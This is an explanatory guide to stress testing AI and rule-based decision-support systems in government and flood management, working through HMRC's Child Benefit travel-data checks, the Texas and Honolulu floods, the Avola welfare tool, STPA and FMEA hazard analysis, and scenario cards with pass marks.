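# Stress testing AI decision-support systems in government and environmental management

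## What is tested, and why accuracy on ordinary cases is not enough

A decision-support system is software whose output (a score, forecast, summary or recommendation) informs a decision that a person or public body formally makes. Governments use such systems to check benefit claims, rank child-protection referrals, assess offenders on probation, warn of floods and set fishing quotas. Some follow rules written by programmers, and others use language models.

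The decision chain runs from data collection through the model and the staff to the decision, its effects, appeal and correction. A stress test checks whether that chain still meets stated requirements under severe but plausible conditions, such as sensors failing during a storm, or claims tripling in a week while half the experienced staff are away. The term comes from engineering and banking. Testing the software alone would miss how people use its output. Staff may fail to act on a good forecast, which makes it useless, or a competent person may check a crude data match before it does much harm.

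### A benefit claim and a flood warning

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. When a parent applies, HMRC checks data on births, residency and immigration status before paying. After that it may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, so it relies on parents to report that they have moved abroad, and some do not. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to identify these parents.

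The Home Office matched Child Benefit claimants against airline passenger records and returned the names of those who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or longer. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped 12% of the matches because the claimant evidently still worked in Britain. For nearly all the rest, HMRC suspended payment, asked for proof of residence and judged the replies. It found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

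HMRC scaled the process up from August 2025, with three differences. Experienced staff were not available, so it used temporary staff and moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it thought the check was too hard for them. It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. The matching reached back five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, of whom 59% turned out to be eligible. Some of that 59% may reflect leniency, since HMRC had by then started to accept confirmation by telephone without documents. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, ran a simplified payroll check on the open ones and had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November.

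To warn of floods, Britain's environment agencies constantly monitor rainfall, river levels and sea conditions, as the Met Office's *Flood warnings guide* explains. Forecasters then rate the risk in every local authority area of England and Wales on a grid of four levels of likelihood and four of impact. According to the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, the user guide to this daily forecast, they present the reasonable worst case rather than their best estimate, so events often turn out milder than forecast. In England a duty officer decides whether to issue a warning, according to The Flood Hub, a flood-information website. The public gets one of three messages, which the Environment Agency's *Flood alerts and warnings* defines: flooding is possible, flooding is expected, or flooding could endanger life.

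Once an agency issues a warning, the response depends on people outside it. The National Weather Service issued a warning at 1:14 a.m. on 4 July 2025, the night of a flash flood that killed at least 135 people in central Texas. At Camp Mystic, a summer camp, 25 campers and two counsellors died. State investigators concluded that the camp had no adequate evacuation plan, that its leaders had taken away the counsellors' phones, and that the director did not call his son for help until shortly after 3 a.m. (KSAT, *State investigators issue final Camp Mystic report detailing cascading failures*, 2026).

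WTOP News' *Flying blind* (2026) describes what went wrong in Honolulu in March 2026. A weather radar had been out of service for a week, forecasts called for a few inches of rain, and a stream gauge rose two feet in two hours without prompting officials to warn the public. Most corrections to flood warning systems happen between floods. Texas overhauled its system after 2025, and *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system* (Mallonee, 2026) reports that a flood in July 2026 showed both what the changes had achieved and what remained to be done.

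### Four kinds of system

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types by what each allows officials, auditors and citizens to do. Four types are enough for planning tests if we group the learned models that experts can read with those they cannot.

A **rule engine** applies rules that people wrote in code. American benefit platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN are examples, and Rystrøm and colleagues trace their failures to wrongly coded rules and to software that distorted the policy behind it. A correctly coded rule can also fail on data its author did not foresee. HMRC's travel match was in effect such a rule. People who flew out from Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, across the land border, met its condition even though they had not moved abroad.

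A **predictive model** derives its rule from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. An auditor can inspect the regression's coefficients, but cannot read a deep neural network that way. Both kinds of model can reproduce old inequalities, and both can fail when conditions change. *HaorFloodAlert* (2026), a flash-flood model for Bangladesh, was right 90.9% of the time in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the records and tests it on the rest. In a ten-day live run in 2026, it did well on eight days, but its estimated flood probability dropped to 4.4% on a day when the water was still high, because the rain forecast was declining faster than the river. Giving the all-clear too early is a serious error for a warning system.

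Dublin is to pilot a system that could warn of major floods 13 to 21 hours ahead, according to Costa (2026) in *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin*. The Irish Times' *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (2026) reports that its development drew on a decade of council data. Those ten years include a lot of rain but probably few extreme floods, which limits how well the data can show the system's performance in them.

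A **generative system** writes text, usually with a model that an outside company trained for general use. It typically fails by giving wrong answers in fluent prose. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly advised that employers could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. A generative system's explanations may also misrepresent how it produced an answer. Such systems are also hard to test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that traditional software testing relies on deterministic behaviour and known right answers, and that machine learning breaks both assumptions. Some designers therefore limit what the language model does. In *Community HydroAgent* (2026), it works within explicit hydrological rules and helps choose settings for a physical model. The physical model makes the forecast, and human forecasters review it before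 any warning goes out.

An **agent** is a generative system with tools that let it query databases, fill in forms or send messages over many steps. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to work more like an agent. Because an error in one step can affect later steps before anyone checks, Rystrøm and colleagues want overseers to watch the system and interrupt it while it runs, instead of checking results afterwards. They also argue that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents do administrative work. Even an agency that uses no agents could be affected, because citizens' agents could file more requests than its staff can process.

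### Governance mechanisms

A governance mechanism is a way to prevent, catch or correct bad decisions. The five most important are human review, monitoring, audit, appeal and shutdown, and HMRC had a version of each.

*Human review* means a member of staff looks at the system's output before the decision takes effect and can depart from it (an override). HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, opened every enquiry and suspended every payment. This was nominally human review, but the reviewers lacked the experience to do the one check that would have cleared many eligible people.

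*Monitoring* means following chosen indicators while the system is in use. HMRC counted non-compliant claims and losses prevented, but had no direct measure of how claimants fared. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, but telephone calls did, from 403 in the week of 22 September to 2,798 in the week of 20 October. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, about ten weeks after the rollout began. Testers call this interval the *detection delay*, meaning the time between the start of a fault and its recognition by someone able to act on it. The delay was harmful because HMRC was still opening enquiries at an increasing rate, reaching a weekly peak of 5,240 in the week of 20 October.

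*Appeal* lets the claimant contest the result. Here that meant a "Mandatory Reconsideration", in which HMRC looks at the decision again, and then a formal appeal. To use it, the claimant must understand what to contest. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), which deals with food benefits in California, points out that people cannot meaningfully challenge decisions that nobody can explain. Appeal is also inherently slow, because it begins after the money has stopped.

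An *audit* checks the system and its operators against a stated standard. HMRC's internal auditors reported in December 2025 that the scheme had no single senior owner and that staff had dropped the early payroll check without a formal risk assessment. *Shutdown* is the power to stop using the system, and it requires a fallback procedure for staff to follow once the system is off. HMRC used this power when it halted new enquiries. It restarted them in March 2026 at 50 cases a week, this time giving claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments.

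So the mechanisms existed, but nobody had established whether they would work with inexperienced staff and 6.5 times as many enquiries as in the pilot.

### Validation, audit, stress test, failure analysis

People often use these words interchangeably, and an organisation that has done one of the four may believe it has done the others.

| Activity | Question | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | How often is the system right on the cases it usually meets? | A representative sample with known outcomes |
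| Audit | Do the system and its operators comply with the rules? | Laws, policies, standards, records |
| Stress test | Does the decision chain still meet its requirements in severe but plausible conditions? | Disruption scenarios and pass marks |
| Failure analysis | How could the system fail, or why did it? | Process maps, incident records, interviews |

HMRC's pilot was a fairly good validation, with real claimants and a measured result. The result held for the process HMRC had piloted, but it was weak evidence of how a process with different staff, a different letter and a longer search period would perform. An audit against the data-sharing agreement would not have caught the five-year search either, because the agreement allowed it.

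There is some direct evidence that audits catch few problems before they first occur. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a language-model agent system in everyday use. Its operators reviewed the system's first 15 incidents to see whether their audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. It could have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the cause lay in a dimension the audit had never covered. After adding checks for these incidents, the operators reported that the audit blocked 87% of repeats. This is one system, and the operators assessed their own audit, but the pattern is unsurprising because people write audit rules after something has gone wrong.

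Stress testing also differs from risk modelling. Van Loo's 2022 law review article *Stress Testing Governance* compares risk modelling to a cardiologist's blood test and a stress test to putting the patient on a treadmill. A risk model might estimate the chance of a pandemic, whereas a stress test makes officials take decisions in a simulated one, so its result is conditional on that scenario. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) applies the idea to written policies. It raises the capability of an imagined AI system step by step to find the point at which a university's public documents no longer yield a complete response. The paper explicitly makes no claim that any university is generally ready or unready.

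Before a failure happens, analysts can look for hazards, which are states of the decision chain that lead to harm when conditions are bad. Suspending payment before checking the payroll was a hazard because it harmed a claimant who had cancelled a holiday, even though it did no harm to one who really had emigrated. Failure analysis can also look for causes after the event, as in the inquiry into a faulty risk tool at the Dutch probation service.

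### How an average hides a crisis

A hypothetical tool that sorts applications for emergency housing is right in 98% of 10,000 ordinary cases but in 60% of 200 cases that arrive during a flood. Its overall accuracy is 97.3% (9,920 of 10,200 cases), so it would pass if the agency set a pass mark of 95% overall. Even if it got every flood case wrong, it would still pass with 96.1%.

Crisis cases make up only about 2% of the total, so a fall of ten percentage points in crisis accuracy lowers the average by only 0.2 points. Suppose the supplier retunes the tool so that it is right in 98.5% of ordinary cases and 40% of flood cases. Overall accuracy rises slightly, to 97.4%, and the agency records an improvement. Averaging over more cases would not help, and neither would a modest random sample. A sample of 500 cases would include about ten from the flood, too few to distinguish 60% accuracy from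 80% with any confidence. The average also counts every error equally, although the original tool's 80 flood errors would fall in the same few days, affecting people with nowhere to sleep and staff with no time to double-check.

Averaging real performance figures can also hide local failures. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) examined the Texas flood warnings. According to Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood*, the area around Hunt had 106 minutes between the warning and flood stage, while Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, had 26. The average of the two is 66 minutes, which meets the service's goal of 65. The inspector general objected to averaging for this reason and recommended reporting by location because it is closer to what the public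 experiences.

Crisis performance should be reported separately, but a figure such as "60% in floods" needs more context. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes dividing people's performance after their AI advice deteriorates by their performance before. The same calculation puts the invented tool at 0.60 / 0.98, or 61% of its normal level. Liu also averages the shortfall over time, because a brief dip and a long collapse can have the same lowest point. Liu argues that such figures are meaningful only if the tester states the function to protect, the baseline, the disturbance, the period of observation, and the process measures that help to explain the response, such as how often people accepted the advice.

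Stress-test results should still be reported alongside performance on ordinary cases. People who reject all advice look resilient when the advice is bad, but they also lose the benefit of good advice. Similarly, a flood service that warned every town every night would never miss a flood, but people would soon stop responding to its warnings.

### The order of work

The steps below build on one another, though a surprise late on will usually send the team back to the start.

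1. **Map** the decision chain and mark its hazards. A map of HMRC's process would have shown that the payroll check was the main step protecting eligible people from suspension.
2. **Write disruption scenarios**, each an account of a specific disturbance with its size, timing and duration. Fix the pass mark, the level below which the system fails, before anyone has seen a result.
3. **Test the parts.** Give the model extreme, missing and altered inputs, and try the rules on awkward cases such as a journey home over a land border.
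4. **Test the whole**, staff included. A shadow run puts real cases through the system without letting its output affect them. Seeded errors, known wrong outputs placed among realistic ones, show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Rehearsals show whether the fallback works.
5. **Investigate** failures, whether they occurred in a test or in service, until the cause is clear enough to remove.
6. **Measure** how oversight, appeal and shutdown perform under load. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long, on average, it had taken to reinstate a payment.
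7. **Act** on the results. American officials role-played a deadly pandemic the year before COVID-19 and found critical shortcomings, and Van Loo's complaint is that exercises of this kind have too often failed to make agencies much readier for the crisis that followed.

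## Mapping the decision chain and its hazards

A map of the decision chain shows which steps protect people, as the early payroll check did at HMRC, and what could make each one fail. Engineers have two well-established methods for drawing such a map. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from the harm and work back to the people and software whose actions could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each part in turn and work out what happens when it breaks.

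STPA is the newer of the two. Its standard guide, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), treats staff and organisations as parts of the system alongside the machines. A companion method, CAST, applies the same theory to past accidents.

### A welfare tool in a Dutch municipality

Caseworkers in one Dutch municipality consult a tool called Avola when they decide whether someone qualifies for welfare. Avola is a rule engine that applies the articles of welfare law to an applicant's data and advises the caseworker, who makes the decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues at TU Delft analysed Avola with STPA. They wanted to know how much of the system an outsider could reconstruct from the municipality's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses.

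The researchers worked in five stages with eight participants. They interviewed four municipal staff, drafted a preliminary map from the register entry and other documents, and held a workshop on the register with two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Two of the municipal staff and the four workshop participants then corrected the map in separate three-hour sessions, one for each group. Each person spent 40 minutes alone with the map and a worksheet of 11 questions before comparing notes with the others. In the last stage, the researchers merged the six maps into one and carried out the rest of the STPA themselves.

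### Losses and hazards

An STPA begins by identifying losses, which are outcomes that anyone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. The losses in the Avola study include denial of benefits, deterioration of the system's performance, and a citizen's inability to contest a decision.

The next step is to list the hazards, the system states that lead to those losses when conditions are bad. Each has to be something the operators can control. In Leveson and Thomas's example, the designers of a nuclear plant can control whether radioactive material escapes, but not the wind. Similarly, a municipality can control whether eligible applicants go unpaid, but not whether a refused applicant has savings to live on. A hazard should describe the whole system and leave causes for later, because an analyst who writes "distracted caseworker" at this point has already narrowed the search. Seven to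 ten hazards are usually enough.

The Delft team used "hazard" more loosely than Leveson and Thomas, who would probably call one of the team's hazards, "opaque decision logic", a cause. A clearer explanation on the caseworker's screen seems to solve the problem if opacity is the hazard, but if the hazard is that eligible applicants go unpaid, the tester still has to find out whether the new screen makes any difference to that.

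Each hazard can be restated as a requirement, such as that eligible applicants must receive their benefit. Leveson and Thomas also write requirements for what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if the municipality wrongly refuses someone, it must notice the error and start paying within a set number of days. This second kind of requirement is especially useful for stress testing because it states what review, monitoring and appeal have to achieve.

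### Who controls whom

The analyst then draws a diagram of authority, with the most senior body at the top. Downward arrows show control actions, such as instructions, approvals and decisions on claims, and upward arrows show feedback. In Avola's case, the city council sits above the aldermen, the senior local politicians who commission the tool and approve or reject it before use. Below them, a product owner manages Avola's development and maintenance, and caseworkers decide claims. Complaints, incident reports and risk assessments travel upwards. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, since people may ignore an instruction and feedback may arrive late or never.

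Drawing the diagram makes some flaws visible immediately. One person may have to decide without the feedback they need, while another gets the feedback but has no power to act on it. The aldermen rely on risk assessments to decide whether to approve a tool. The municipality's fundamental-rights assessment of Avola included a question about which error metrics it used, and the answer was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Unless the aldermen had figures from elsewhere, they could reject the tool but had no error rate to base that decision on.

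### Unsafe control actions

For every downward arrow, the analyst asks how that action could lead to a hazard. It could do so in four ways: someone does not take the action, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table applies these to two actions in a welfare office. The entries are invented, although the Delft team also lists one of them, a change request that nobody makes.

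| How it goes wrong | Caseworker pays a benefit | Product owner orders a rule correction |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The applicant is eligible, but the data are out of date | Many complaints share a cause, but nobody has compared them |
| Given wrongly | The applicant's new job has ended the entitlement | The correction misstates the law |
| Wrong time | Payment starts after the applicant has lost their home | The correction arrives months after the law changed |
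| Stopped too soon or kept too long | Payment stops while an appeal is pending | Not applicable, because an order has no duration |

Each entry needs a context, since paying a benefit is harmful only in some circumstances. Leveson and Thomas reject leaving an entry out because a safeguard already exists. Wrongful refusals therefore belong in the table even though applicants can appeal. The appeal process may fail, and the municipality would want to avoid wrongful refusals even if every appeal succeeded.

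### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Equipment may break, a rule may be wrong, or someone else may give a bad instruction. Often the person deciding has a false picture of the situation because feedback was missing or misleading. The analyst must also consider correct actions that have no effect, as when a caseworker grants a benefit and the payment system rejects the bank details. Leveson and Thomas want complete scenarios instead of lists of single causes, because a list doesn't show how the causes combine.

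The Delft team wrote four scenarios that follow one citizen outwards from the caseworker's desk:

- **The caseworker.** A check against government databases fails because the citizen's data are out of date, and Avola gives the wrong advice. The caseworker believes that Avola simply applies the law, trusts the advice and refuses the benefit.
- **The complaint.** The citizen complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compares complaints, a fault that affects many people looks like a series of unrelated ones, and the developer never corrects it.
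- **The ombudsman.** The citizen turns to the ombudsman, who asks how the law became rules. The fundamental-rights assessment mentions "legal tests" but does not describe them.
- **The court.** A civil society organisation considers suing, but even a freedom of information request would yield no error figures to use as evidence.

The register entry contained little of this. It recorded that the caseworker had the final say, but not how much time caseworkers had or what consequences they would face for disagreeing with Avola. It gave no details of the data-protection and fundamental-rights assessments beyond the fact that the municipality had done them. Civil society participants asked who had taken part in the assessments, when, and whether the results still applied to the current version of the software.

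### What eight participants can support

The study shows that a careful reader of this register entry would have missed serious and plausible hazards, though not that any of them has happened. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment they read, and they did not measure how often Avola is wrong or how often caseworkers overrule it.

Because no caseworkers, applicants or developers took part, the first scenario relies on earlier research into people's trust in software and on outsiders' accounts of conditions in the office. A caseworker might have told the team how often stale data turn up, and whether staff know to look for them and have time to do so.

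The study also cannot separate the value of the workshops from the value of seeing internal documents. The findings about missing error metrics and undescribed legal tests came from the fundamental-rights assessment, which the municipality shared with the researchers. An experienced analyst with the same document and no workshop might also have found much of this. Nobody tested this, and the study covered one tool in one municipality. A tester should treat the four scenarios as hypotheses and could check the first, for example, fairly easily by comparing a sample of refusals with up-to-date data.

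### Algorithm registers as a source for testers

A register is still a sensible place to start, especially for an outsider. Avola's entry named the data it used, the legal articles behind the rules and the complaints procedure, which was enough for a first draft of the map. But few registers include questions about what happens when something goes wrong. Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. Only the American inventory had a field for appeals, and agencies often left it empty. Only the American and Dutch ones included questions about risks.

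Many systems are also missing from the national register altogether. In October 2024 the Dutch audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, and found 5% of them in the register, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The register has since grown, from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), but a count of entries cannot show how many systems are missing. The pressure to register was not very strong either. The economic affairs ministry's target for the end of 2025 included registering at least one "impactful" algorithm from each of its organisations that had any, according to a document on the government's publication site, Officiële Bekendmakingen.

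Definitions of AI can leave further gaps in registers. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato note in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) that the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as AI exclude logistic regression. A register using that definition could omit a tool like the one that scores families in Allegheny County. Peljto and colleagues also describe research which found that registration is useful inside the agency, because officials have to consider whether a system is justified and what its legal basis is. A tester can use blank fields to raise similar questions. For example, one Algorithm Register entry, for an online municipal service still in development, has nothing under "impact assessment", so the tester should ask whether anyone has done one.

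### Scoring the parts

FMEA is much older than STPA. It dates from an American military procedure of 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes four stages of FMEA: list the ways each part could fail, establish the causes and effects, rank the failures by risk, and fix the worst.

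Analysts typically rank failures by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The product of the three scores is the *risk priority number*, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment using Fuzzy Theory* (2020) explains. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies the method to a clinical process in which a model looks for lesions in scans. It gives one failure 8 for severity and, because staff would be unlikely to notice it, 10 for detection. The detection score helps public bodies because, to assign it, they have to consider who would notice the error.

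Multiplying the scores can rank a severe failure level with a minor one, or even below it, as two invented failures in a welfare office show. A rule update might wrongly refuse people who have just left prison and have no other income, which scores 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 4 for detection. The software might also time out and force caseworkers to retype a form, which scores 3, 6 and 4. Both products are 72, so the two failures rank equally, even though a wrongful refusal leaves someone destitute and retyping a form takes ten minutes. If the office gets slightly better at spotting wrongful refusals, lowering their detection score to 3, their product falls to 54 and the retyping becomes the higher priority.

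Such ties are common, because the thousand possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. The scores are also rankings rather than quantities, so a severity of 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. Small disagreements can also change the product substantially. If a colleague scored the frequency of wrongful refusals as 3 instead of 2, the product would rise from 72 to 108.

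*Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment using Fuzzy Theory* suggests letting experts give their ratings in words and using a formula to convert them into numbers. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to have language models draft the analysis. The models list possible failures quickly but score them inconsistently, so people have to check the results. A simpler remedy is to sort failures by severity first and use the other two scores only to order those of similar severity.

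### When to use which

FMEA is the better choice when parts fail separately and there are records of how often they fail. A flood service could use it for river gauges, batteries and radio links. It works less well when harm occurs even though every part is working as its designers intended. According to slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, FMEA finds things that are unreliable but not unsafe, while STPA finds things that are unsafe but not unreliable.

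HMRC's travel match is a good example of the second kind, because it could flag people who came home over the Irish land border without any component failing. An analyst checking each part for failures could easily have found nothing wrong. They would have been more likely to find the problem by asking when suspending a payment would be harmful, provided they knew how people in Northern Ireland travel.

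*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) narrows the gap between the methods with an "AI-FMEA" that also covers staff who trust software too much, unclear escalation paths and weak control of changes. However, the analyst still starts from things that fail.

Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the guide to STPA, go further and claim that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found and more, and cost much less. For evidence, they refer readers to presentations at STPA's own workshops. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which also favours STPA, calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts. A small council probably cannot afford a full STPA for every tool it uses. It would do well to reserve STPA for decisions that can cost someone their income, home, child or safety, and use FMEA for the equipment.

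### The hazards that analysts miss

Neither method proves its list complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe action "provably complete", which is plausible for the types but not for the contexts, which are unlimited. The Delft team lists nine types, but the extra ones, such as an action of the wrong size, are mostly varieties of the four. An analyst can fill in every cell of the table and still not think of the land border. Seven years after the *Handbook*, Thomas (2025) proposed a more formal procedure for the last step in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

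Two teams working separately can estimate how many hazards they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it found half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so they missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

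It is therefore better to ask people with different experience. In the Avola study, civil society staff added complaint routes that the register had left out, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also pointed out that freedom of information requests are too hard for most citizens to use. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map and doubted that it suited their work. One observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. But an ombudsman's researcher also raised the problem of out-of-date data, which is where the first loss scenario starts. Analysts who want an ombudsman's help should probably ask the staff for cases and translate those into the diagram themselves.

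Unlike either group of outsiders, applicants and caseworkers know which letters people misunderstand, which documents are impossible to get and which warnings everyone clicks away. Interviewing a dozen of each, including applicants who gave up on their claims, would fill the largest gap in the Delft study.

Past complaints are another good source because they describe problems people actually had. The team can draw up a list of hazards from half of a year's complaints, then try to match each complaint in the other half to a hazard on the list. Any complaint that doesn't match suggests a missing hazard, and the share that do match gives a rough measure of the list's coverage. Complaints leave out people who do not know that software was involved or do not know how to complain. At HMRC, telephone calls rose sharply while complaints did not, so call logs and appeal files are worth including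 too.

### The ranked list

This work produces a list of hazards in order of importance, each with the mechanism that is supposed to stop it. Ranking is not one of STPA's basic steps, and the contents page of a guide by VTT, a Finnish research institute, lists it under extensions. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking hazards by the losses they lead to. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) has reviewers agree on both impact and likelihood. It makes sense for a public body to rank hazards by how serious the loss is and how many people it affects, and to note likelihood separately, because the likelihood is usually a guess for a new system.

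This invented list is for a municipality with a tool like Avola:

| Hazard | Scenario | Mechanism | What testers need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A whole group of eligible people goes unpaid | A wrong rule refuses everyone in shared housing | Monitoring: staff compare complaints | How many refusals pass before someone sees the pattern |
| 2. An eligible person goes unpaid | Avola uses an old address | Human review by the caseworker | How often caseworkers notice, and how often on a busy day |
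| 3. A wrongly refused person stays refused | The complaint returns to the caseworker who made the decision | Appeal to someone else | How long it takes to restore payment when there is a backlog |
| 4. Nobody receives a decision | Avola is unavailable for a week | Fallback: staff decide from the written rules | How many claims they can decide in a day |
| 5. An ineligible person is paid and must repay | A new job goes unreported | Audit of a sample of payments | How large the debt has become by then |

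Each hazard needs at least one mechanism. *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (2020) separates prevention, detection and response, which makes it quick to see where protection is weak. In the second row, human review may prevent a wrongful refusal, but the list includes nothing that would detect one afterwards. If a row has no mechanism, the municipality has to decide what it should be before testing.

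The team should also record which hazards it dismissed and why. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* recommends recording even cases that carry no risk, so that assumptions do not go unexamined. For example, a municipality might reasonably dismiss stale data as a hazard because an experienced caseworker calls every applicant before refusing a claim. If temporary staff who do not make these calls later replace the caseworker, the team can see from the recorded reason that the hazard belongs back on the list.

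## Writing disruption scenarios and setting pass marks

A hazard from the ranked list, such as "an eligible person goes unpaid", is too general to test as written. The team has to turn it into a particular bad week and decide beforehand how much harm counts as failure. Both fit on a single page, called the scenario card.

### The scenario card

This invented card takes the first hazard on the municipality's list, in which a whole group of eligible people goes unpaid.

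| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A rule update treats everyone at a shared address as one household |
| Size | 40 of the week's 400 applicants live in shared housing, and the tool advises refusing all of them |
| Duration | Until someone orders a correction; the tester ends the exercise after six weeks |
| What staff know, and when | On day 1, a release note that mentions "household definitions"; from day 8, complaints |
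| What is already going wrong | Two of ten caseworkers are ill, and complaints wait three weeks for a reply |
| Requirement at stake | Eligible applicants receive their benefit |
| Pass mark | Someone who can order a correction recognises the pattern within ten working days, and everyone wrongly refused has their money five working days later |

What a test measures depends on what staff are told. If the tester announces on the first day that a rule is wrong, the exercise measures only how quickly staff can repair it. If staff get a vague release note and then some angry telephone calls, the exercise also measures how long they take to detect the error, which was about ten weeks at HMRC.

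Planners easily leave the fifth entry blank because they imagine the crisis arriving at a well-run office. It matters on this card because, with a three-week wait for replies, the complaints that arrive on day 8 will sit unread until after the deadline. The municipality will therefore fail unless someone notices the pattern another way.

### Kinds of disturbance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, gives them a list of scenarios to consider. The list covers corrupted or manipulated data, the loss of buildings or key people, the loss of outside services, disruption at other firms, and the loss of technology. A public body could start from the same list, but most of these scenarios involve something failing or becoming unavailable. A decision-support system can also fail when all its parts work, because the population, the law or the workload has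 changed. The examples below are invented.

| Disturbance | In a welfare office | In a flood service |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or late data | Payroll records are three weeks old | River gauges stop reporting |
| Changed population or climate | A factory closes, and people who have never claimed before apply | Heavy rain falls on ground drier than any in the records |
| Surge in demand | Claims triple in a week | Six rivers rise on the same night |
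| Change of law | A new entitlement begins before the software includes it | A different body must now approve evacuations |
| Silent change of model | The supplier updates the language model that summarises cases | A weather centre alters the rain forecast that feeds the river model |
| Loss of supplier | The software company goes bankrupt | A satellite operator stops sharing its data |
| Loss of staff | Half the experienced caseworkers leave | The one forecaster who knows the river is ill |
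| Deliberate manipulation | Applicants learn which answers avoid a check | Someone sends false gauge readings |

For most rows, the team should write one card in which something is missing and another in which it is present but wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, expects firms to test for both. The second kind is often more dangerous because it is harder to notice. A forecaster can see the gap on the screen when a gauge stops reporting, but may take readings stuck at 1.2 metres as a sign that the river is calm.

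### A flood warning that fails only at night

In an invented example, a town needs 6 hours to evacuate and its flood service normally forecasts a flood 12 hours ahead. Failed gauges delay the forecast by 3 hours, a late data feed delays it by another 2, and getting an evacuation approved at night takes 2 more. Twelve hours' warning is more realistic for a large river than for a flash flood.

| What goes wrong | Hours left | Result |
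|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | Pass |
| Gauges | 9 | Pass |
| Data feed | 10 | Pass |
| Night approval | 10 | Pass |
| Gauges and data feed | 7 | Pass |
| Gauges and night approval | 7 | Pass |
| Data feed and night approval | 8 | Pass |
| All three | 5 | Fail |

The service has 6 hours to spare, and the three delays total 7 hours. A team that tested every disturbance alone and then every pair would get six passes and could reasonably conclude that the service was safe.

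How often disturbances coincide depends on whether they share a cause. Suppose that in a severe storm the gauges fail one time in five, the feed is late one time in five, and half of all storms peak at night. If these are unrelated, all three happen together in one severe storm in 50. If the same power cut always causes both the gauge failure and the late feed, all three happen together in one in ten. When choosing combinations, the team should look first for disturbances that a single event could cause.

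Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because the eight kinds of disturbance above give 28 pairs and 56 sets of three. A team can add up the delays on paper and rehearse only the combinations whose total comes close to the limit, but this assumes that the combined delay equals the sum of the separate ones. Two delays may overlap if the forecasters would have been waiting for the late feed anyway, or one may lengthen another if the official on call refuses to approve a night evacuation without gauge readings.

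The table also helps in choosing a remedy. Letting the duty officer order an evacuation at night without further approval would leave 7 hours in the worst case and would probably cost less than new gauges.

### How severe to make it

A scenario that has already happened is the easiest to defend, because nobody can call it implausible. The PRA's *Scenario testing* suggests that firms draw on past incidents and near misses, including those in other industries and countries. A flood service elsewhere could replay Honolulu's flood of March 2026, including the radar outage. However, an organisation replaying its own crisis has often fixed the fault that caused it, so it may pass easily and learn little about the next crisis.

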